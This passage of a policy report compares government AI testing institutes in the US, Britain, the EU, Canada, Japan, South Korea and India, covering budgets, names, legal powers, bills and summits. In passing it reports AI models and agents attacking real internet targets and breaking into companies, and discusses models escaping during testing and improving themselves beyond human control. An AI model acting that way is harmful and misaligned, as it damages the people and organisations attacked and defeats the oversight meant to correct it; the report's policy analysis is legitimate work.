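A less visible change may matter more. Two former government officials told the Associated Press that officials at the institute were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. Some people welcome this because staff who are closer to the president could get more attention and perhaps more money. Critics fear that political appointees will soften or bury findings that embarrass the industry. Both could happen, and because the arrangement is informal, the White House can influence the testers without having to take responsibility for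 what they find. A formal reporting line to the president, with a duty to publish a summary, would give the institute the same access with less risk.

### Budget and staff

Congress gives the institute $10 million a year, the budget reported by the Associated Press. The institute has also borrowed $10 million from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for improving government computing. It is spending the loan over two years, which adds $5 million to each and explains why Transformer puts this year's budget at about $15 million. The $10 million figure is better for judging how much Congress values the work, and the $15 million figure for judging how much testing the institute can afford now.

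The two outlets' comparisons with Britain differ for the same reason. The Associated Press says the British institute has eight times as much money as the American one, which would be $80 million. Transformer says almost six times as much, which would be just under $90 million based on a US budget of $15 million. Both accounts therefore put the British budget between $80 million and $90 million.

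Congress gave the American institute $10 million in 2024 too, so its regular funding has not grown, while models have become far more capable and take much more work to test. There is no reliable public count of its staff. It had about a dozen in October 2024, and Transformer wrote in July 2026 that the British institute had more than three times as many people. Some have left since. The American institute still has a reputation for having some of the best technical talent in Washington, though good testers can earn much more at the companies whose models they test.

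### Bills to fund, move or strengthen it

In the summer of 2026, members of the House of Representatives were working on two bills that would establish the institute in law. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had drafted the larger one, the Great American AI Act.

| | AI Security and Innovation Act | Great American AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|
| Money | $20 million | $100 million |
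| Place in government | Stays in NIST while officials study a move | Leaves NIST but stays in the Commerce Department |
| Duties | Puts its present work into law | Also licenses and oversees private auditors of AI models |
| Duties for developers | None | Must have a licensed auditor, but need not follow its advice |
| Position in July 2026 | The House science committee had worked on it in late June | Not yet introduced |

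The smaller bill would mainly protect the institute from being ignored or abolished. The bill's $20 million is only $5 million more than the institute has this year, and about a quarter of the British institute's budget. The bill's supporters tried to add more money, but House rules barred them from exceeding the Appropriations Committee's ceiling. Charlie Bullock of LawAI thought the bill would let the institute do much the same work "a little bit better".

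The larger draft would come closer to solving the problem of influence. If every frontier developer had to have a licensed auditor, the institute could refuse a licence to an auditor that was incompetent or too close to its client. That would fill the biggest gap in the accord, but a company could still release a model despite a damning report. The $100 million is also not guaranteed, because it is only an authorisation and Congress would have to vote separately to provide the money.

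The draft met opposition over a different clause, which most Democrats thought would override state AI laws too broadly. Its sponsors then tried to pass parts of it separately. Any bill not passed by the time the new Congress meets in January 2027 will lapse. Democrats will control both houses and can decide whether to revive it without that clause.

Some members of the science committee have talked about moving the institute out of the Commerce Department, to the Department of Energy, War or State. They argue that Commerce exists to promote economic growth, which can conflict with telling a company its product is dangerous. The Energy Department has supercomputers and long experience with nuclear secrets. But secrecy is already one of the institute's problems, and moving it to a weapons department would probably make that worse. Making the institute an independent agency inside Commerce,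 with its own budget and a director whom the White House could not remove in four days, seems a better way to protect it.

### Safety in name, or testing without influence

One reading of this history is that the Trump administration set safety aside in name only, and that critics are making too much of the name change. Officials removed the word "safety" from the institute's name, but the institute kept testing. It has examined unreleased models with their safeguards off, and companies that had no agreement with it under Biden have since signed one. In late 2026 it was asking for comments on draft guidance for measuring how much AI helps people attempting dangerous tasks. Biden's institute might well have published the same document under a different title.

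The view that the government merely disliked the word "safety" is a fair account of 2025, at least for weapons and hacking. It is less fair about bias and misinformation, which officials dropped. It also doesn't explain the most damaging decisions of 2026, which had nothing to do with the name. The White House removed a director and stopped most publication, and Trump gave the leading role in frontier testing to security agencies.

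The other interpretation is that the institute kept testing models but had no influence. The strongest evidence is the Mythos and Fable episode, in which the government made a drastic decision on a question the institute had just studied and apparently made little use of its findings. The companies' own documentation also supports this interpretation. In it, they credit the British institute with finding several vulnerabilities in GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable, and the American institute with finding none.

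However, influence can be hard to see from outside. The American testers give their results to companies in confidence, and a developer may have fixed a flaw without saying who found it. Security agencies may also have forbidden any mention of the institute's work. The lack of public credit shows that the institute has less public influence than its British counterpart, but only suggests that it has less influence overall.

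The administration has also responded to danger. It cut off two of the most capable models in the world, which no other government has done, and asked the NSA to watch for more. It seems to treat AI safety as a security matter for a few trusted officials. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, told the Associated Press that this approach favours secrecy and overshadows the risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights. The approach also has a practical weakness, because officials who decide in private can act fast, as they did in June, but can also give in quickly to the next person who lobbies them.

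The second reading therefore fits the evidence better, though the testers may have had some effect on companies that nobody outside can measure. Officials could prove that reading wrong fairly easily by naming one release that a company delayed or changed because of what the institute found, and saying what the problem was.

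## How other governments have set the priorities of their AI institutes

Britain removed "safety" from its AI institute's name nearly four months before the United States did, and for a different reason. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, treated safety standards as having held innovators back. Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, argued that AI would bring the country little growth unless somebody dealt with the risks.

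### Why Britain chose "security"

Kyle announced the new name at a security conference in Munich on 14 February 2025 and explained it to Parliament ten days later. In a letter to Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that Britain could not seize AI's opportunities without mitigating the risks. In his written statement, reproduced in UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), he applied this to the government's whole plan for AI-led prosperity. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, he gave the commercial reason that businesses will use AI only if they can trust it.

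Jensen Huang of Nvidia later made the same argument at the White House. The argument is stronger for a government than for a chipmaker, because a public institute can test for harms to people who aren't customers, such as the victims of a cyberattack.

The institute stopped working on bias and freedom of speech. Kyle said in Munich that its staff were scientists who should not be deciding what counts as discrimination. He wrote that his department was handling bias in other ways, including the Fairness Innovation Challenge, a competition for new ways to reduce it. But the competition doesn't give anyone the access to unreleased models that the institute had.

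The institute gained a criminal misuse team, which works with the Home Office on subjects such as AI-made images of child sexual abuse. It also partnered with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the defence ministry's research body, to study scientific abilities that have both civilian and military uses. A few weeks after DeepSeek surprised Western governments, Kyle told the institute to test models from any country, open or closed.

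The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the industry, was wary of the defence work. Khlaaf (2025), its chief AI scientist, warned that superficial checks done in the name of security could lead to systems being approved before they were ready. She argued that frontier models have security holes of their own and that an adversary might extract sensitive data from them. She wanted evaluators kept apart from any partnership with the industry.

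The UK government had announced such a partnership along with the new name. It said Anthropic would help it explore how AI could improve public services, while the institute went on testing Anthropic's models. The institute doesn't seem to have gone easy on the company so far, since it published an account in 2026 of Anthropic's Mythos 5 model attacking real targets on the internet. But the ties have grown. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic offered a new government biosecurity laboratory up to £200 million in free use of their models, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). If the government relies on such gifts, it may find it harder to publish bad news about the donors.

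### Whether the new name changed the work

Kyle told Parliament that the new name reflected priorities the team had always had, and he said in the press release that its work "won't change". This was mostly true, but the institute did stop its work on bias, which had been a small part of what it did. Its 2023 founding paper had listed biased outputs among the subjects the institute would test, and in 2024 its staff found that a model gave poorer teenagers worse career advice.

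Critics had more reason to fear for the work on loss of control, because "security" usually suggests hackers and spies, but that work has since become more prominent at the institute. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK's AI Safety Institute Rebrands Amid Government Strategy Shift* was too narrow in predicting that the institute would now be dedicated to countering AI cyber threats. Kyle had already written in his letter that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them.

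The institute continued to raise safety concerns after it dropped the word "safety" from its name. On 29 November 2026, 21 months after the change, it wrote to Andy Burnham, who had become prime minister in July. It told him that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though it was "highly uncertain" about this. It also said there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

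The AI Security Institute has also awarded more than £15 million in grants for research into solutions, and Britain runs a fund with partner countries for alignment research. The AI minister told Parliament in a written answer, *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2025), that the institute had tested more than 30 models by October 2025. The change of name therefore seems to have mattered less in Britain than in the United States, where officials also changed the institute's leadership, reporting and right to publish.

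### Money and influence

The British institute's budget was falling before the events of 2026. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *DSIT Research and Development (R&D) plans to 2029/2030* (2025) gave it £66 million for the year to March 2026 and then £60 million a year until 2030. That is a 9% cut, and inflation would further reduce the value of the money over those four years. The department described this as enough to maintain current operations, but models were becoming more capable and taking longer to test.

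The extra £120 million announced in October 2026 reverses that. The Treasury did not say how long the money has to last. If the institute spends it over the three years from April 2027, its budget will rise from £60 million to £100 million a year. Mint's *AI oversight* already called the institute the world's best-funded agency for testing advanced AI. The October Budget also included £40 million for a separate unit to investigate incidents involving rogue agents, according to Professional Security Magazine's *Budget comments* (2026).

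Technology companies wanted the institute to have more money. Their trade association, techUK, asked for it before the Budget and called the result a "welcome win" in *Budget Bytes* (2026). The companies have good reason to like an institute that finds flaws in their products without charge and can't stop them from selling those products. Their support is some evidence that the testing is competent, but it would be better evidence of the institute's value to the public if the institute could block a product's sale.

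Britain's AI institute has unusually good access to the prime minister. Transformer reports that Jade Leung, the institute's chief technology officer, also advises him on AI, and that an interim director came from GCHQ, the communications intelligence agency. Burnham published the November letter and based a speech to MPs on it. No American president has done anything similar with the US institute's findings.

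The institute gives Parliament less attention. The Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained in September that it had asked in July to meet the institute, which took almost two months to suggest a date, when MPs would be away. Because the institute has no legal duties, it can easily put off the people who are supposed to scrutinise it.

### Borrowed access

In August 2026 Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said that Britain was the only country outside the United States with access to almost every frontier model from the major Western companies, according to IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow*. He also said that ministers would consider legislation if voluntary testing stopped working.

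The arrangement for British testing before release partly stopped working within weeks. On 1 September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without letting British testers examine it first. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that this was the first Anthropic model the testers had missed. Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, told MPs that no organisation outside the United States had received the model. The White House request to withhold new models came later that month.

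British ministers and officials regained the access in October through persuasion. Narayan partly credited a meeting between technology executives and King Charles, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. When reporters asked whether the arrangement would last, he said a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", The Indian Express reported.

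A British law might not have prevented this. Parliament can require a company to submit a model for testing before selling it in Britain, but it cannot make the US government allow the model's export. A law could still make the dispute costly for the company and its government, because the company could not sell the model in Britain without the test.

### The promised AI bill

No law requires the British institute to exist. It has outlasted two prime ministers and its parent department, which the government abolished, according to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*.

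Labour promised legislation on the most powerful models in the King's Speech of July 2024, which set out the government's plans for new laws. It then told MPs that it would soon consult on binding rules and put the institute on a statutory footing, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*. It first planned a narrow bill requiring companies to submit their models to the institute for testing. Mediafax's *Marea Britanie amână reglementarea inteligenței artificiale și plănuiește o lege mai cuprinzătoare*, a Romanian report from June 2025, says that ministers delayed the bill to stay in line with the Trump administration and avoid discouraging investment. They said they would later introduce a "comprehensive" bill that also dealt with copyright. Musicians and technology companies were fighting bitterly over copyright, so including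 it was unlikely to speed up the legislation.

When an MP asked the following month whether the institute would get legal powers, the minister answered that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use (Clark, 2025, *AI Security Institute*). That is reasonable for hiring software or a medical chatbot, but it does little about a model that escapes during testing, before anyone has put it to use.

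Narayan defended the same position in February 2026, in evidence published as the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026). Baroness Chakrabarti asked him which British regulators could block an AI system before release. His main example was a data protection law that sets conditions for automated decisions. Otherwise, he said, regulators mostly check compliance after release, while the institute studies the model beforehand and helps reduce the risks. In March, Computer Weekly's *The upcoming King’s Speech* reported that 20 months had passed since the original promise without a bill or a consultation.

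The break-ins of July 2026 increased the pressure. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced a bill to prohibit superintelligence, but Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* says it is unlikely to get far without government support. The article also reports that ministers had rejected a "kill switch", a power to turn off a model in an emergency. In the survey that Mediafax cites, 88% of Britons wanted the government to be able to stop the use of an AI product that posed serious risks.

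In October, Narayan told AI companies, "if you can't adequately control the risks, do not release the system". David Sacks had given Anthropic and OpenAI nearly the same advice a month earlier, but neither man proposed a way to make companies follow it. In ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, said that Narayan's plans contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on developers. She added that even the duty to report incidents might fall on the victims, such as a hospital or water company, rather than on the developer. In *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, Breese (2026) reported that the government was struggling to agree on how far the rules should go and which risks they should cover.

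*Guardrails for growth* (2026), published by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee on 18 November, lists ten gaps in British law. The government has no statutory right to see a model and no power to halt one. Developers need not report incidents or produce evidence of safety before release, and nobody controls how they use a model internally. The committee accepted Kyle's reasoning about growth. It cited estimates that AI could add up to £38 billion a year to British output, more than 600 times the institute's £60 million budget, but only if people trust it. On those figures, Britain is spending very little on safety relative to the gains its ministers say depend on it.

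Burnham gave the government's latest position on 30 November. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* describes a new Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and a proposed "Manchester Compact" for the G20 group of large economies, which Britain leads in 2027. Members would agree to keep humans in control of AI, require developers to be open about risks and report incidents quickly, let independent experts check developers' work, and direct AI towards public benefit. A domestic law would follow, and Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that it has no timetable.

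There is a case for this order. The most capable models come from the United States and China, and a company facing strict British rules could launch in Britain last. An international standard would also spare developers from complying with different rules in each country.

But the G20 summit is not until November 2027, and *How the UK should push for safer AI* (Krasodomski, 2026) argues that the plan needs the support of both Washington and Beijing. Trump has called worldwide AI regulation a "globalist scheme", according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. If Britain waits for agreement, Trump can delay its law by refusing to sign. Some duties could start sooner without driving anyone away. Large developers already have to report serious incidents to California, so Britain could ask for the same reports at almost no extra cost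 to them. Burnham accepts that some safeguards may have to begin before the summit, and this would be an easy one to start with.

### The European Union: powers first, some duties later

The EU's AI Office does much of what an institute does, but it also enforces the AI Act, the EU's main AI law. Its staff can demand documents from a company, test its models and order it to fix a problem. If that fails, they can restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the European market. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual revenue, or €15 million if that is higher. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be $1.5 billion, compared with $1 million for a first violation in New York.

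The Act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025. Developers have to document how a model works, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If a model poses "systemic risk", its developer must also assess and reduce serious risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses such a risk. Models already on sale when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. The AI Office could not punish anyone in the first year, but its full enforcement role was due to begin on 2 August 2026, according to ComplexDiscovery. Four months is too short to judge how boldly it will use those powers against an American company.

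The "digital omnibus" postponed the Act's duties for high-risk uses but did not change that date. High-risk uses include software that analyses CVs, evaluates school exams or assesses loan applications (Euronews, 2025). The European Commission proposed the delay in November 2025. The final regulation was published on 24 July 2026 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026) and took effect three days later, less than a week before many of the duties were due to start.

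| Part of the AI Act | Original date | Date now |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| AI Office's power to enforce them | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring software | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

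The main reason for the delay was that the technical standards and official guidelines were late. The Act requires a high-risk system to be accurate, for example, but companies need the standards to know how to measure and prove accuracy. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that the EU wanted companies to have the standards and guidelines before the duties began, and Pinsent Masons gives the same reason. Without standards, a small company would have had to guess what compliance meant, even after paying lawyers for advice. The Commission was responsible for some of the missing guidelines, so the delay partly made up for its own lateness. It also wanted to lighten the burden on business, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) makes clear.

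The EU's digital omnibus is the clearest example of a government deferring safety rules without abandoning them. The duties remain in law with new dates and will apply automatically unless legislators act again. *Digital Omnibus Package on Artificial Intelligence adopted*, from Slovenia's communications regulator AKOS, confirms that the AI Act still bases its rules on risk. The omnibus also added some prohibited uses and expanded the AI Office's enforcement role, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Britain's own AI bill, by contrast, has no text or date.

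The delay still has drawbacks. A rejected job applicant has to wait 16 more months for the Act's protection, although privacy and equality laws still apply. The Act also largely exempts high-risk systems that are already on the market when the duties begin, unless the maker later changes the design significantly. A company that sells hiring software in early 2027 might therefore avoid the duties for years by leaving the design largely unchanged, so part of the postponement could become permanent. A second delay would also be easier to pass than the first, particularly if the standards are late again.

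Britain, too, told its institute to stop studying bias in hiring and lending. Both governments have kept working on the most extreme dangers of AI while giving less attention, at least for now, to smaller harms that are already happening.

### Canada, Japan, South Korea and India

These four governments have made rather different choices, although none has an institute that can block a model and all hope to build their own AI industries.

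Canada opened its institute in November 2024 to study the risks of advanced AI, with C$50 million over five years, which is less per year than the United States spends. Seven months later Evan Solomon, the country's first AI minister, said Canada would stop "over-indexing on warnings and regulation" so that the economy could benefit. He kept the institute, which has since written some of the most useful guidance on what testers should disclose. Canada has no general AI law, because a bill that covered high-impact systems lapsed when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025.

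Japan's institute develops testing methods and safety guides. In late 2025 it had about 30 staff, and the government said it wanted to double that number quickly and eventually reach about 200, which it said was roughly the size of Britain's institute. Ministers have also said they want Japan to be the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI, and its 2025 AI law contains no fines. The government seems to want to learn more about the risks without adding more rules, which is a coherent policy as long as companies cooperate.

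South Korea started its institute in November 2024 inside a state research centre for electronics, with plans for about 30 staff. It evaluates risks and helps Korean companies meet foreign safety requirements. Yoo Sang-im, then the science minister, called safety a precondition for AI's continued growth, much as Kyle would a few months later. Unlike Britain, South Korea then passed a law, the AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026 and includes safety duties for the largest models. The government promised not to impose fines for at least a year, but the duties still apply, so companies have to start preparing and officials can find out which rules don't work.

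India announced its institute in January 2025. It is a network of universities and other partners that build tools suited to Indian languages and conditions. The national AI programme set aside about ₹20 crore (some $2.4 million), or 0.2% of its total budget, for safe and trusted AI. Ashwini Vaishnaw, the minister responsible, favours what he calls a techno-legal approach, which relies on technical tools such as deepfake detectors for much of what other countries do through legislation. This approach may suit fraud and fake videos, but it would do little about an AI agent that escapes from a laboratory in California. An Indian law could hardly prevent such an escape either.

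### From Bletchley to New Delhi

The names of the international AI summits show the same change of emphasis. The first, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, was the AI Safety Summit. The next three were the AI Seoul Summit, the AI Action Summit in Paris and the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi.

At the Bletchley summit, 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, governments gave innovation and inclusion the same priority as safety, and 16 companies promised to publish plans for managing severe risks. Seoul still probably achieved more for safety than Bletchley, because the companies' promises were specific enough for outsiders to check.

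At the Paris summit in February 2025, about 60 countries endorsed a declaration calling for AI that was open, inclusive, ethical and safe. The United States and Britain refused to sign. JD Vance had just told the summit that he had not come to talk about safety. The British government gave nearly the opposite reason, saying the text did too little about national security and global AI governance. Kyle renamed the institute three days after the summit, and many people saw the refusal and the new name as signs that Britain was following Washington. Given the reported reason for delaying the AI bill, they were at least partly right.

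Narayan described the New Delhi summit of February 2026 to the human rights committee soon after he returned. He said about 250 people had attended the Bletchley summit, compared with 250,000 in New Delhi. He called the earlier conversation insular and elite, and welcomed the move from "abstract, very long-term questions" to harms people were already experiencing, such as violence against women and dangers to children. He also rejected the idea of a trade-off between innovation and safety, and said he was more interested in where they overlap.

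A summit that includes more people's views is an improvement, and poor countries have good reason to care more about cheap models that work on a phone than about superintelligence. But the long-term questions soon became immediate. Five months after New Delhi, AI agents were breaking into companies, and four months after that, Burnham was warning MPs about AI that could improve itself without human direction. He now wants human control "at every level" of AI development, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*. In less than a year, the British government has moved most of the way back to the concerns of Bletchley.

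The institutes' own network changed in a similar way. Its founding statement (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024) described technical organisations that aimed to advance AI safety. In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which MLex reported under the headline *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025). The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presented the change as a focus on long-term priorities and announced that Britain would coordinate the group. The new name was probably also easier for the Americans to accept, since their own institute had dropped "safety" from its name six months earlier.

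The network still produces practical work. In 2026 members met in Seoul and completed their first joint guidance, which is for outside evaluators. The AI Security Institute reports that the guidance covers how to choose a test, make results comparable and draw out a model's full abilities, since a badly run test can make a model look weaker than it is. Singapore's institute also wrote about testing a whole system, including its tools and settings, instead of the model alone. This work is timely because the companies that signed the White House accord have to hire outside auditors or evaluators by the end of December. But members share methods and have not agreed on what to do with a bad result. India, which hosted the last summit, was not among the network's ten members.

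### How the institutes compare

Only the EU can require access to a model. Testers elsewhere need the company's consent, and sometimes the US government's as well. The row for the United States uses Transformer's figures, and the staff numbers for Asia are the latest public ones, from 2024 and 2025.

| Institute | Mandate | Money or staff | Legal power over developers | What it publishes | Access to models |
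|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Weapons, cyberattack, crime and loss of control | £60 million a year, plus £120 million over an unstated period | None | Selected test results and trends | Voluntary, usually before release |
| US institute (CAISSI) | Security tests, standards and help for American industry | $10 million a year, plus $5 million a year from a two-year loan | None | Little since June 2026, apart from tests of Chinese models | Voluntary, often before release |
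| EU AI Office | Enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models | More than 125 staff in 2025, for all its work | Can demand information, impose fines and restrict or withdraw models | Guidelines and a code of practice | Can require it by law |
| Canada | Research on the risks of advanced AI | C$50 million over five years | None | Research and advice on testing | Voluntary |
| Japan | Testing methods and safety guides | About 30 staff, with a target of about 200 | None | Guides for developers and testers | Voluntary |
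| South Korea | Evaluate risks and help companies meet safety rules | About 30 staff planned | None, though a ministry enforces the AI Basic Act | Research and testing methods | Voluntary |
| India | Safety tools suited to Indian conditions | About ₹20 crore for safe and trusted AI | None | Tools and guidelines | Voluntary |
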